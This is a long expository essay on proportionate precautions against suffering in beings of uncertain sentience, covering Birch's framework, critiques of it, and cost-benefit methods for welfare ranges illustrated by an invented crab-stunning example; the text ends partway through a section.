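# Proportionate precautions against the risk of suffering

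## What makes a precaution against suffering proportionate

A precaution against suffering is a measure to reduce the risk of causing pain or distress, taken without conclusive evidence that the risk is real. People may be unsure how bad the suffering would be, how long it would last, or whether the being can suffer at all. Examples include anaesthetising an insect before dissecting it and giving pain relief to a patient who shows no sign of awareness. Precautions take time and money, and some require giving up research or food, so people have to decide how much is enough. A proportionate precaution does enough to reduce the risk without imposing more harm or burden than that requires.

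The fullest account of the idea is *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. It starts from a case in which doctors did too little. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when she contracted encephalomyelitis, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but responded to nobody, a condition clinicians call a prolonged disorder of consciousness. Staff gave her a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe for breathing) and a feeding tube, but explained neither to her because they presumed she was unconscious. She later began to respond again, learned to communicate through a keyboard, and reported that she had been conscious. The suction through her mouth had terrified her. "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain," she wrote. She had also wondered why she did not eat.

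Birch argues that Bainbridge's doctors are not excused by the fact that nobody meant to hurt her. They treated the question of whether she was conscious as settled when it was still open. Talking to her about the tube would have taken a few minutes, and they didn't need proof that she was conscious to justify doing it. Her case is easy in most other ways, because she was an adult human, the precautions were easy to take, and she could tell people afterwards what they had got wrong. A crab or an insect can't give such an account, and protecting it may cost an industry a lot of money.

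Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for conscious experiences with valence, which are experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A creature whose experiences were all neutral would be conscious but not sentient in this sense. Sentience is also distinct from intelligence, self-awareness and mere responsiveness. In 2022, a research group trained about a million cultured neurons in a dish to play the video game Pong slightly better, and called the network sentient because it adapted to stimulation. Birch objects that by this definition the living cells of a brain-dead person would probably count as sentient too, which would make the word useless for ethics and policy.

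A risk of suffering here means a realistic possibility that an action will cause suffering, whether or not anyone has estimated the probability.

### From caution to doing enough

When a being's sentience is in doubt, people can mistakenly treat it as if it felt nothing, or go to needless trouble to protect it. Birch argues that denying sentience where it exists tends to lead to terrible harm, whereas needless protection mostly wastes money and attention, and the harm it does is usually milder and easier to control. This is the reason for the familiar advice to err on the side of caution. Tomasz Żuradzki, one of more than twenty commentators on Birch's book in the journal *Animal Sentience*, asked in 2026 for a justification of this priority that is more sensitive to the domain. The request is fair, because the asymmetry is clear in Bainbridge's case but less clear for research on neural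 organoids, small models of brain tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells. Birch himself describes the potential medical benefits of this research as very large, and some of the harm from needless restraint would fall on patients.

Even where the asymmetry holds, the advice to err on the side of caution gives little guidance. As Birch remarks, almost any action, from a ruinously expensive safeguard to a token gesture, can pass for following it. A usable standard has to specify how much precaution is enough.

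One long-standing candidate for a standard of proportionality is to reduce suffering as far as is reasonably possible. Michael Banner, a Christian theologian who chaired the UK's Animals in Science Committee, proposed a version of it in the 1990s. Under his principles, some harms to animals are never permissible. Any other harm must be justified by a good that people realistically seek and that outweighs the harm. People must still keep a justified harm as small as is reasonably possible. The philosopher Federico Zuolo arrived at a similar formula in 2020 when he looked for a rule about animals that citizens of a liberal society could share.

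Birch thinks the last step asks for too much, because stopping is nearly always a reasonable possibility. Humans could stop farming animals and experimenting on them. They could stop driving, which would spare the animals that cars hit, and they could all adopt the practices of Jainism, an Indian religion whose ascetics wear mouth-cloths and carry brooms as part of a discipline of non-violence. Some people think everyone should live like this, but people don't generally agree that everyone must, and Birch wants a standard that people with very different values can agree on.

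A defender of Banner could answer that the word "reasonably" already excludes giving up the car, which is a natural reading. But then the principle depends entirely on that word, with no indication of what makes a demand reasonable. Birch at least names the considerations in his alternative. He writes that proportionate steps "do enough to reduce the risk of causing suffering", once people have taken into account everything relevant, including the strength of the reasons for pursuing the activity and any evidence of how severe the suffering might be and how long it might last.

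More protection is needed when there is evidence that a procedure causes hours of severe pain, or when the reason for carrying it out is weak. If the reason is weak enough, as with hurting an animal for fun, the only proportionate response is to stop. A strong reason, such as gaining medical knowledge that nobody can obtain in another way, can justify continuing with safeguards. A precaution can also be excessive, because it brings harms of its own that the reduction in risk has to justify. A drastic response is not justified when the evidence for a risk is thin.

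Birch admits that "enough" is vague, but some cases are clear. The owner of a sick pet who follows all the relevant veterinary advice is doing enough, while someone who torments an animal for no good reason is not. Most disputes about farms and laboratories fall between these cases, and there the definition clarifies what is in dispute but doesn't settle it.

### Three principles

Birch builds the idea into three principles, which he hopes that people of any reasonable outlook can accept.

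Under the first, everyone ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering can be gratuitous because the activity that causes it is indefensible. Torturing an animal for amusement is indefensible on any reasonable ethical view, so there is no point in discussing safeguards for it. Suffering can also be gratuitous when the activity is defensible, as many people think farming and animal research are, but the people carrying it out fail to take proportionate precautions. Suppose two laboratories run the same experiment for the same good reason, but only one gives pain relief that would not affect the results. The avoidable pain in the other laboratory is gratuitous, whereas any pain that remains in the careful one after proportionate efforts to prevent it is not.

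Much therefore depends on which activities count as defensible, and Birch's test for this is undemanding. An activity passes if at least one view within what he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement gives a strong reason for it. The zone includes utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, animal rights views and the major religious traditions. A position falls outside it if it rests on speculation without evidence, if its holder refuses to look at new evidence, or if its values are abhorrent. Birch's example of abhorrent values is wanting to maximise the suffering of all other animals because humans are the top predator.

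Birch argues that each of these views can support the duty in its own way. A utilitarian derives it from the badness of pain. A Kantian may see it as a duty people owe to themselves to cultivate a good character. Christians, Jews and Muslims can appeal to stewardship over creation, and Jains, Hindus and Buddhists to *ahimsa*, or non-violence. They will still disagree about what the duty demands because the principle is so broad, and John Adenitire has objected that it risks sinking to the lowest common denominator.

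The first principle by itself gives no guidance when people do not know whether a being can suffer, as the review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out. Birch rejects outright the idea of leaving such cases to private conviction, which would allow cooks to boil crabs alive as long as they doubted that crabs feel anything. Under his second principle, when the evidence makes a being a "sentience candidate", a term with a precise definition, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions would be proportionate. A person who misses the risk through ignorance of the evidence is negligent, and one who knows of it but refuses to take proportionate steps is reckless. In either case, if the animal does suffer, its suffering is gratuitous even though nobody intended it.

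This second principle requires people to ask which precautions would be proportionate and to reach a decision, rather than leave the matter open indefinitely. They may decide to do nothing. Birch imagines that scientists one day find good evidence of sentience in dust mites. People would then have to consider the mites, but might reasonably conclude that no measure to help them would be proportionate.

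The third principle is that assessments of proportionality should be informed, democratic and inclusive, and that people should revisit them periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears. Birch suggests having a citizens' panel of randomly selected members of the public apply four tests, which he abbreviates as PARC.

### What triggers the duty

That people should not run excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering is close to a truism, as Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, observe. Its practical force depends on where the threshold for action lies. Birch's threshold is the idea of a sentience candidate, and a being must meet two conditions to cross it:

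- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the being.
- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

Some beings fall short of this standard but might meet it after more research. Birch calls such a being an investigation priority when human activity affects it in ways that would call for precautions if it were a candidate, and the right response is to gather evidence urgently. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he recommends that decision-makers stop asking "Is it sentient?", which nobody can answer with confidence, and ask instead whether a being is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither. They can answer that question using existing evidence.

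Birch classes all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, crabs, lobsters and adult insects. He classes spiders, snails, nematode worms, insect larvae and the suborder of crustaceans that includes many farmed prawns as investigation priorities. The same fly can therefore be a priority as a larva and a candidate as an adult. This change reflects what researchers have found out about each life stage and does not show that larvae feel less.

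To fix what counts as a realistic possibility, Birch looks for agreement one level up. Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain make sentience possible, but he thinks that they can agree on the range of answers that deserve a hearing when decisions are at stake. From the least to the most inclusive, the answers are:

1. Sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It needs the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so only mammals have it.
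3. It needs the neocortex in mammals, but other structures can do the same work elsewhere, such as the pallium in birds.
4. It needs only older structures around the midbrain, and all vertebrates could have it.
5. It needs the midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex of an insect's brain.

Invertebrates come into consideration only because of the third and fifth answers. An octopus has no neocortex, but it might have something that serves an equivalent function, and researchers can investigate whether it does.

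The range also excludes many theories, including any that locates consciousness by counting neurons. Such a theory would place consciousness in the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with some 16 billion in the cortex. But people born without a cerebellum can develop normally apart from problems with movement, so nobody should base policy on such a theory. At the restrictive end, Birch excludes the view that sentience requires language. Patients who lose their language after a brain injury and then recover it can often give vivid accounts of what they experienced in between.

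A being can therefore be a candidate even if it is unlikely to be sentient, but not merely because nobody can rule sentience out, since at present nobody can conclusively rule it out for anything. Doctors already work with a limit of this kind. They may lawfully remove organs from a brain-dead registered donor, although no theory proves that the remaining living tissue feels nothing.

Birch has revised his standard of evidence before. His paper *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) proposed a version of the precautionary principle for animals. Rachael Brown, a philosopher of biology, described its evidential rule as requiring statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in an order of animals. She objected that this would miss a species for which several weak lines of evidence all pointed the same way. Birch's later definition of a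 sentience candidate has no such requirement, so several weak findings could satisfy it if together they made sentience a realistic possibility and provided enough information to design precautions.

### Lakhany's dilemma

A harder objection is that Birch's bar takes a side in the dispute about what consciousness is, although he wants to guide action without doing so. Farhan Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, raises it in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026). Birch accepts biopsychism, the idea that every living thing is sentient, including bacteria, as a reasonable view. *Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries* names Reber, Baluška and Miller, as well as Meincke, among those who hold it. But plants and single-celled organisms do not qualify as candidates under Birch's framework. Lakhany argues that Birch excludes plants by demanding a kind of evidence that biopsychists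 consider irrelevant, and that without this demand all life would qualify and the framework could not guide action.

Birch had already replied to this objection in the book, where he calls biopsychism a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis. All living cells respond to their surroundings and treat some stimuli as attractive and others as aversive, but it does not follow that any of this feels like something to the cell. A biopsychist who grants that the view is speculative can agree that only the five positions have enough evidence to shape policy now, and still hope for evidence that widens the range. In a separate piece on plants, Birch applies the same standard to their flexible growth. He argues that nobody takes flexible development as evidence of sentience in an animal, so nobody should take it as evidence in a plant. In octopuses, by contrast, researchers have clearly demonstrated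 the markers of pain first developed for mammals.

This satisfies a biopsychist who holds the view as a hypothesis, but not one who is certain of it or who thinks that being alive is enough evidence. To that extent, Lakhany is right that the bar is not neutral. But Birch never promised neutrality about standards of evidence. He says openly that judging something a candidate involves a value judgement, and his zone of reasonable disagreement excludes those who recommend action on speculation alone.

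The second condition for candidacy also helps Birch. In one of his examples, someone insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria appalling pain and that people should soak their hands in orange juice first to numb the bacteria. Even a person who believed that bacteria were sentient couldn't tell whether the juice helped. Without some knowledge of what hurts a being and what relieves it, no one can compare one precaution with another. A biopsychist who replied that whatever a cell avoids must hurt it would be assuming the point in dispute.

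Under the broad standard, people could still conclude, case by case, that no precaution was proportionate, so it would provide some guidance, contrary to Lakhany's claim. But they would have to do this even for lettuces, because the trigger would no longer work as a filter. This problem is serious enough to give Birch reason to keep the narrower standard and to admit that it commits him to something. In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (2025), he says the book is about what to do when a decision forces people to draw a pragmatic line. Such a line will always disappoint someone who thinks the true boundary lies elsewhere.

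### Relation to other precautionary thinking

Environmental and public health policy have their own precautionary principles. The philosopher Daniel Steel has argued that there are many, for different problems, and that they share a norm he calls the meta-precautionary principle: scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policy. Governments should be ready to manage a risk before they have conclusive evidence. Birch's second principle applies this norm to sentience, where conclusive evidence may not come for a very long time. Like many writers on precaution, he sets a low threshold of evidence for taking precautions, requires them to be proportionate and wants the public involved. He disagrees with those who would ban an activity at the first sign of harm.

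His argument does not rest on theirs, because he starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering and asks what it requires when nobody knows whether a being can suffer. He doubts that any general truth called "the precautionary principle" exists, and he does not argue that precaution is wise for crabs because it is wise in general. Someone could reject precautionary principles for climate change and chemicals and still accept this one. Birch therefore avoids much of the criticism of the general principle as a rule for making decisions. But his case depends heavily on the duty itself and on the claim that overlooking sentience is usually the worse mistake, so Żuradzki's request for a fuller justification matters.

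Precaution can also be a character trait. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe (2017) argue that if there are serious scientific reasons to think an animal can suffer, a decent person will be disposed to notice the animal and take its possible interests into account. They connect this disposition with the legal ideas of negligence and recklessness, which Birch also relies on. A virtuous person walking in the woods would bear in mind that there may be sentient creatures underfoot, but Knutsson and Munthe leave open whether such a person would stay at home.

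Knutsson and Munthe leave it open because of what they call the price of precaution. To justify a particular measure, someone must show that it is worth more than other precautions that would take the same time and money, including precautions for beings that certainly can suffer. Sometimes this is easy to show. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects with cold or carbon dioxide before potentially painful experiments, which took only a few extra minutes. A shopper already buying a tie can choose a synthetic one over silk. Other proposals, such as turning lawns into gravel to reduce the number of insects that live and suffer there, use resources that could serve many other ends, and Knutsson and Munthe find the argument from uncertain sentience much less convincing for these. They add that if the insects feel nothing, the money spent does not benefit them.

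## Setting the level of precaution with a cost-benefit sum

Knutsson and Munthe require people to show that a precaution is a better use of money than the alternatives, which means comparing very different things, such as a crab's pain and a factory's running costs. A cost-benefit sum converts all the expected gains and losses of a measure into a common unit, usually money, and compares the totals. Governments use such sums to help decide on roads, vaccines and pollution limits. Applied to suffering, the method replaces the vague word "enough" with a definite stopping point. People should keep adding safeguards as long as each one brings more benefit than it costs.

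For animals that may be sentient, the benefit is the product of five factors:

**Expected benefit = number of animals × hours of suffering averted per animal × probability of sentience × welfare range × value of averting one human-equivalent hour**

The sum includes the probability of sentience because the animals might not suffer at all. A one-in-ten chance of a million bad hours counts the same as a certain 100,000. The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states a kind of animal can feel, relative to a human's. If an animal has a range of 0.3, its worst pain is roughly three-tenths as intense as the worst human pain. A human-equivalent hour is an hour of suffering as intense as the worst human pain. The formula assumes that the animals are at the bottom of their range the whole time, so an analyst must multiply by a further fraction if the suffering is milder.

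In an invented example, a processor boils 1,000,000 crabs a year, and each suffers for two and a half minutes, a total of 41,667 hours. Stunning the crabs first would avert all of it and cost £500,000 a year. People value averting a human-equivalent hour at £1,000. If it were certain that crabs suffer as intensely as humans can, stunning would be worth about £41.7 million a year.

Someone who gives crabs a 0.1 probability of sentience and a welfare range of 0.01 will estimate the benefit of stunning at about £42,000, or 0.08 times the cost, so stunning looks like a poor use of money. Someone who chooses 0.5 and 0.3 will estimate it at £6.25 million, or 12.5 times the cost. Stunning breaks even when the probability multiplied by the welfare range equals 0.012. The two people agree about what happens in the factory and about the price of suffering, so they can see that they disagree only about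 the probability of sentience and the welfare range.

### Counting the hours

The number of animals and the length of their suffering are usually the easiest factors to estimate. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, has developed a method for this. Its researchers estimate how intense each experience is, how long it lasts and what proportion of the animals have it, then calculate the time an average animal spends at each level of intensity. In the crab example, the average could be two and a half minutes because a fifth of the crabs die in 30 seconds and the rest take three minutes. A full account runs from birth to death and includes breeding stock and any fish fed to the animals.

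These accounts record mild and extreme pain separately. A cost-benefit sum needs one total, so someone has to decide how many hours of mild pain are as bad as an hour of extreme pain. The crab example avoids this step only by assuming that boiling is as bad as anything a crab can feel.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that whether crabs can feel extreme pain is a separate question from whether they are sentient. They treat both capacities as products of evolution that have drawbacks as well as benefits. Mild aversion is often enough to make an animal avoid harm and learn from it. Extreme pain can force an animal to stop everything else and escape, but it also disrupts feeding, reproduction and immunity if it lasts. An animal with a short life or few ways to respond may gain little from extreme pain. This reasoning is speculative, but it implies that new evidence that crabs are sentient is a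 reason to raise the probability of sentience in the sum, and not necessarily the welfare range.

### Comparing what different animals can feel

The welfare range is the hardest factor to estimate because nobody can measure the intensity of a crab's pain and a human's pain on the same instrument. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, point out that economists face a similar problem with humans. They can't measure well-being directly, so they use how much people consume as a proxy, with an adjustable parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Budolfson and Spears propose treating species in the same way. They divide an animal's score on some measurable proxy by the human score and raise the result to a power, ψ:

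**Capacity relative to a human = (animal's score ÷ human score)^ψ**

To get the well-being in an animal's life, they multiply this capacity by the length of the life and by how well the animal is doing compared with the best its species can do.

Their illustration uses the number of neurons in the brain. Humans have about 86 billion, and Budolfson and Spears give an average of 250 million for wild mammals and 8 million for fish. If the exponent ψ is 1, a year of human life is worth about 344 years of mammal life or 10,700 years of fish life. If ψ is 2, the figures rise to almost 120,000 and 120 million. Budolfson and Spears recommend running a policy analysis with both exponents to see whether the best option changes, and they don't try to settle which is right. They describe neuron counts as overly simple for many purposes and expect analysts to replace them with a better proxy where accuracy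 matters.

An animal with 100,000 neurons, their figure for insects, has a capacity of only about 0.000001, even with the exponent more favourable to small animals. If crabs had the same capacity and were certainly sentient, stunning them in the invented example would be worth about £48 a year.

The think tank Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species, trying to improve on estimates that rely on a single proxy. It assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whichever animal has them. Since there is no agreed measure of how intense an experience is, the team began with the functions that pleasure and pain might serve, such as learning and choosing between options. It then searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might vary with those functions.

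Budolfson and Spears need only one number per species, whereas the Rethink Priorities team had to combine dozens of uncertain judgements. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the steps:

1. Reviewers judge how likely it is that the species has each trait. "Likely yes", for example, means a probability between 75% and 100%.
2. A computer uses these probabilities to simulate 10,000 versions of the species, each with its own set of traits.
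3. It adds up the traits in each version, counting those the team is most confident about five times as heavily, and divides the result by the human score. Several models do this in different ways and receive equal weight.
4. The team adjusts the result for the speed at which a flickering light looks steady to the animal, in case this tracks how fast the animal experiences time.
5. It multiplies the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

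Duffy puts the median probability that crabs are sentient at about 0.31, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.85. The team started from three researchers' earlier estimates, then raised or lowered them by comparing a species' signs of sentience with what humans can do unconsciously. If a fly can do only what humans can do without awareness, its behaviour is weak evidence that it feels anything. Duffy admits that the exponent controlling how far this evidence shifts the estimate is "somewhat arbitrary".

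In January 2023, Rethink Priorities published these welfare ranges, in which the human range is 1 and the probability of sentience is already included:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
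| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

The crab figure already includes the probability of sentience, so including that probability again in the formula would discount the crabs twice. The median of 0.023 makes stunning worth about £958,000, nearly twice its cost. But the expected benefit depends on the mean, which is much higher because there is a small chance that crabs have a large welfare range. In Duffy's version of the results, the crab median is 0.026 and the mean is 0.093. Using that mean makes stunning worth about £3.9 million.

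The team treated any trait it had no information about as absent, which lowers the scores of little-studied species. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* also reports that scientists rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which pushes scores up. There is also less evidence for most invertebrates than for land vertebrates, and many of the least studied traits concern emotion, which a welfare range most needs to capture.

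Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders, though the best available. The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Bob Fischer, describes its results as tentative and intended as a proof of concept. Some of its figures differ greatly from earlier ones. For example, its mean for shrimp is 0.27, almost nine times the team's earlier median of 0.031. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive attempt at such comparisons so far, but thinks many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, are too confident in its numbers.

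A more basic worry is that a list of traits may measure the variety of an animal's feelings and miss their intensity. Never falling in love, for example, doesn't make a burn hurt a solitary animal less. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025), a review of 73 publications on including animals in policy evaluation, reports that Fischer concedes this. Its estimates of a chicken's capacity range from 0.000003, which uses neuron counts with an exponent of 2, to Rethink Priorities' 0.332, a difference of about 100,000 times. Dusel and Wieck also think the arguments for giving all species the same capacity are just as strong as the arguments for different ones. If all species had the same capacity, stunning would break even in the crab example at a 1.2% probability of sentience.

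Neuron counts are therefore a poor basis for settling the matter on their own, although Rethink Priorities recommends keeping them as one measure among several. The trait-based estimates use more of the relevant evidence, but their intervals, though wide, don't account for uncertainty about whether the method itself is sound.

### Pricing an hour of suffering

After converting an animal's suffering into a human equivalent, an analyst still has to value it. Health economists commonly use two units for this. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in perfect health, and a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

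Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with hens. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and both ranges extend equally far above and below a neutral point. A hen in a conventional cage is halfway from neutral to the worst life she could have, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way. Moving her to the barn improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. Multiplying by 10% gives 0.025 DALYs a year, or about nine days of healthy human life. If the hen's range instead extended nine times as far below neutral as above it, and the human range stayed the same, the gain would be 0.045 DALYs a year.

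The WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, covers more of life than health. It is based on a survey question that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is a change of one point for one person for one year, so a programme that raises 100 people's answers by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs. In 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury valued a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value of a QALY, on the assumption that the step from a state as bad as death to full health is worth seven points. The higher figure comes from research on how much extra income raises life satisfaction. Crabs can't answer the survey, so using WELLBYs for them still requires a welfare range.

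At £13,000 a point, a year spent at 0 instead of 10 costs £130,000, or about £15 an hour. Valuing a QALY gives a similar result. Dusel and Wieck report that the economists Espinosa and Treich value a day of perfect human health at €402, or about €17 an hour. Both figures are far below the £1,000 an hour in the crab example. At £15 an hour, stunning is worth only about £94,000 even on the generous assumptions of 0.5 and 0.3. That is less than a fifth of its cost, and the break-even value rises from 0.012 to 0.8.

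A price of £15 an hour is probably too low for boiling. It values sparing a person two and a half minutes of the worst pain they could feel at about 63 pence, and almost anyone would pay more than that. Life-satisfaction surveys ask people about their lives as a whole, so they are a poor guide to short periods of agony. The DALY method has a similar weakness. Rethink Priorities defines the best human state as the average well-being of a person in full health, so if the human range is symmetrical, an hour of the worst agony is only as bad as an ordinary healthy hour is good. A price of £1,000 an hour avoids that result, but that choice also needs defending, and it affects the outcome as much as any belief about crabs.

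Published estimates of the monetary cost of poor farm animal welfare vary just as widely. Dusel and Wieck compare three studies that estimate this cost per kilogram of conventional chicken meat. Espinosa and Treich put it at €17 or €62, depending on the point at which they consider a chicken's life no longer worth living, and Rusman and colleagues put it at about €22. Kuruc and McFadden put it at about €4,107, assuming that a farm animal's life is as good as that of a human living on a dollar a day. They admit that this assumption is rather arbitrary.

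Governments have mostly avoided pricing suffering in this way. Dusel and Wieck find that official appraisals in the EU and the UK consider the animals' own perspective when a policy is mainly about animal welfare, but describe the effects in words or non-monetary quantities. For most other policies, officials ignore the effects on animals or count only what matters to humans.

The UK's environment department, Defra, has funded a method for putting a price on animal welfare. In *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits*, Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs (2025) asked 13 animal scientists to score farming conditions from 0, for extreme suffering, to 100, for the highest achievable welfare. The researchers then asked more than 3,000 UK food shoppers to choose between options with different welfare scores and different increases in their food bills. From these choices,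 they estimated what an average household would pay for each extra point.

Giving chickens raised for meat more space, for example, increased their score from 39 to 47. The average household would pay £35 a year for this, or £997 million across the country's 28.4 million households. Pain relief for lambs during castration raised the score from 53 to 56 and was worth £320 million a year. Bennett and colleagues designed these values so that officials could reuse them in later appraisals without a new survey.

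This approach doesn't need a welfare range because it measures what shoppers will pay. For the same reason, an animal that shoppers don't care about would receive a value near zero however much it suffered. Shoppers may also be willing to pay partly for their own health, since 68% thought food from well-kept animals was healthier. The survey covered hens, chickens, pigs, sheep and cattle, so it gives officials a usable figure for public concern about familiar farm animals, but not about crabs.

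### Using the sum when the inputs are poor

Leaving the animals out of the sum because these numbers seem too uncertain has the same effect on the total as giving their suffering a value of zero. Zero is as precise as any other figure, and it is harder to justify for an animal that may well be sentient. Defenders of the method can therefore argue that rough estimates are better than none, provided people use them to learn which assumptions matter.

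A sensitivity analysis does this by changing one input at a time. In the crab example, with the price held at £1,000 an hour, the published estimates give these results:

| Estimate used for crabs | Probability × range | Benefit a year | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budolfson and Spears, 100,000 neurons, ψ = 1, sentience certain | 0.0000012 | £48 | 0.0001 |
| Low invented values | 0.001 | £42,000 | 0.08 |
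| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.023 | £958,000 | 1.9 |
| Duffy, mean | 0.093 | £3.9 million | 7.8 |
| High invented values | 0.15 | £6.25 million | 12.5 |
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 0.414 | £17.3 million | 34.5 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the break-even value of 0.012, so the decision depends on which estimates people trust. Miscounting the crabs by 10% would change each benefit by only 10%. Research money should therefore go to studying what crabs can feel, or how to price short, intense pain, before it goes to a better count.

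Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a precaution and works back to the benefit needed to justify it. Stunning costs 50 pence per crab, so people can ask whether sparing a crab two and a half minutes of boiling is worth that much. They can answer without agreeing on a welfare range, and may give the same answer for different reasons. Dusel and Wieck note that governments in the EU, the UK and Germany already break down the cost of farm animal policies per animal. However, the calculation gives only the cost, so someone still has to judge whether the benefit is large enough.

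Sometimes the break-even value is so low that the dispute no longer affects the decision. If stunning cost £20,000 a year instead of £500,000, even the low invented values would justify it. Only someone who relied on neuron counts or put a much lower price on the suffering would still object.

The same reasoning can set the level of precaution when there are several options. Suppose the processor could also buy a cheaper stunner for £200,000 a year that averts 80% of the suffering. At £1,000 an hour, the best choice depends on the probability multiplied by the range:

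- Below 0.006, neither machine is worth buying.
- Between 0.006 and 0.036, the cheaper one is best.
- Above 0.036, the full stunner is best, because averting the last 20% of the suffering is worth more than the extra £300,000.

The cheaper machine is therefore the better choice under the Rethink Priorities median for crabs, while the full stunner is better under Duffy's mean. Since the method aims at the greatest expected benefit, its users should use the mean. A processor who compared only the full stunner's total benefit with its total cost would have missed this choice, because the full stunner passes that test at the median too.

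We can rule out some options without estimating a welfare range. A £600,000 machine that averted 90% of the suffering would cost more than the full stunner and leave the crabs worse off, so no probability of sentience or price of pain could make it the better choice. Time-in-pain accounts can reveal similar cases on farms, where one housing system may cost more than another and also leave the animals with more hours of pain at every level of intensity. People who reject a common currency for suffering can still accept these comparisons, because they don't require trading pain against money.

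## The objection that suffering cannot be put into one sum

Few choices are as easy as rejecting a stunner that costs more and hurts the crabs more. Better protection usually costs more, and someone has to decide how much it is worth paying to spare an animal. Critics doubt that a cost-benefit sum can settle this. They have four separate reasons, which are easy to run together:

- People do not agree on the probability that a crab or an insect is sentient.
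- Animals cannot report what they feel, so nobody can measure their suffering with the surveys that researchers use for human well-being.
- Even with good measurements for two species, no rule for converting one into the other has a clearly better claim than its rivals.
- There is no neutral way to weight suffering against other things people value, such as knowledge, livelihoods and liberty.

These objections challenge the sum in different ways. An objection could show that the sum is impossible, because there is no figure to enter or no way to add the figures up. It could show only that the sum is imprecise, so the answer should be a wide range, which more research could narrow. Or it could show that the sum lacks authority, so that analysts can do the arithmetic but nobody else has to accept the result as a decision, however much research is done.

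### Disagreement about the probability of sentience

Birch accepts that everyone who thinks about whether crabs feel pain has some degree of belief that they do, but he denies that people agree on a precise probability. If a sum uses one person's estimate of 0.3, a reader who would have said 0.05 has no reason to trust the total.

Defenders of the sum reply that analysts can use ranges instead of single figures. Rethink Priorities' *How to Measure Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status* proposed estimating the uncertainty at every step of a comparison between species. The crab example shows how far this can go. Duffy's 90% interval for the probability that crabs are sentient runs from 0.08 to 0.85. At £1,000 for a human-equivalent hour, stunning has these expected benefits:

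| Crab's welfare range, if it is sentient | Benefit at 0.08 | Benefit at 0.85 | Compared with the £500,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £33,000 | £354,000 | Lower at both ends |
| 0.03 | £100,000 | £1.06 million | Lower at one end, higher at the other |
| 0.3 | £1 million | £10.6 million | Higher at both ends |

People with very different beliefs about crab sentience should reach the same verdict on stunning unless the welfare range lies between about 0.014 and 0.15. Within those limits, reporting a range of probabilities shows their disagreement but does not resolve it. An analyst could average people's probabilities to get a single answer, but would have to choose whose to include.

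People who agree on the probability of sentience can still disagree about how to treat the risk. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome will pay for stunning even if crabs are unlikely to be sentient, because a million of them might be in agony. Someone who hates wasting money will want better evidence first. Żuradzki asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between competing forms of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies. Someone who simply multiplies by the probability avoids both forms, but is still choosing how to treat risk.

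The choice doesn't always matter. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes the most abundant wild animals as having low and vague probabilities of sentience, but concludes that doing nothing about wild animal welfare is hard to justify whatever one's attitude to risk. Finding a particular level of spending that is justified under every attitude to risk is much harder than arguing against inaction.

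Disagreement about probabilities therefore makes the sum imprecise, but the sum is still useful unless the plausible range includes the break-even point and nobody can narrow it.

### Measuring feeling without self-report

One unit, the WELLBY, relies on surveys. This is a serious problem because, as Birch points out, questionnaires are of little use for beings at the edge of sentience. But scientists have other ways to measure how an animal is doing. Browning (2023) explains in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that they record behaviour and physiological changes, such as calls and heart rate, under many conditions to find the animal's best and worst levels. They can then work out where it currently stands between the two.

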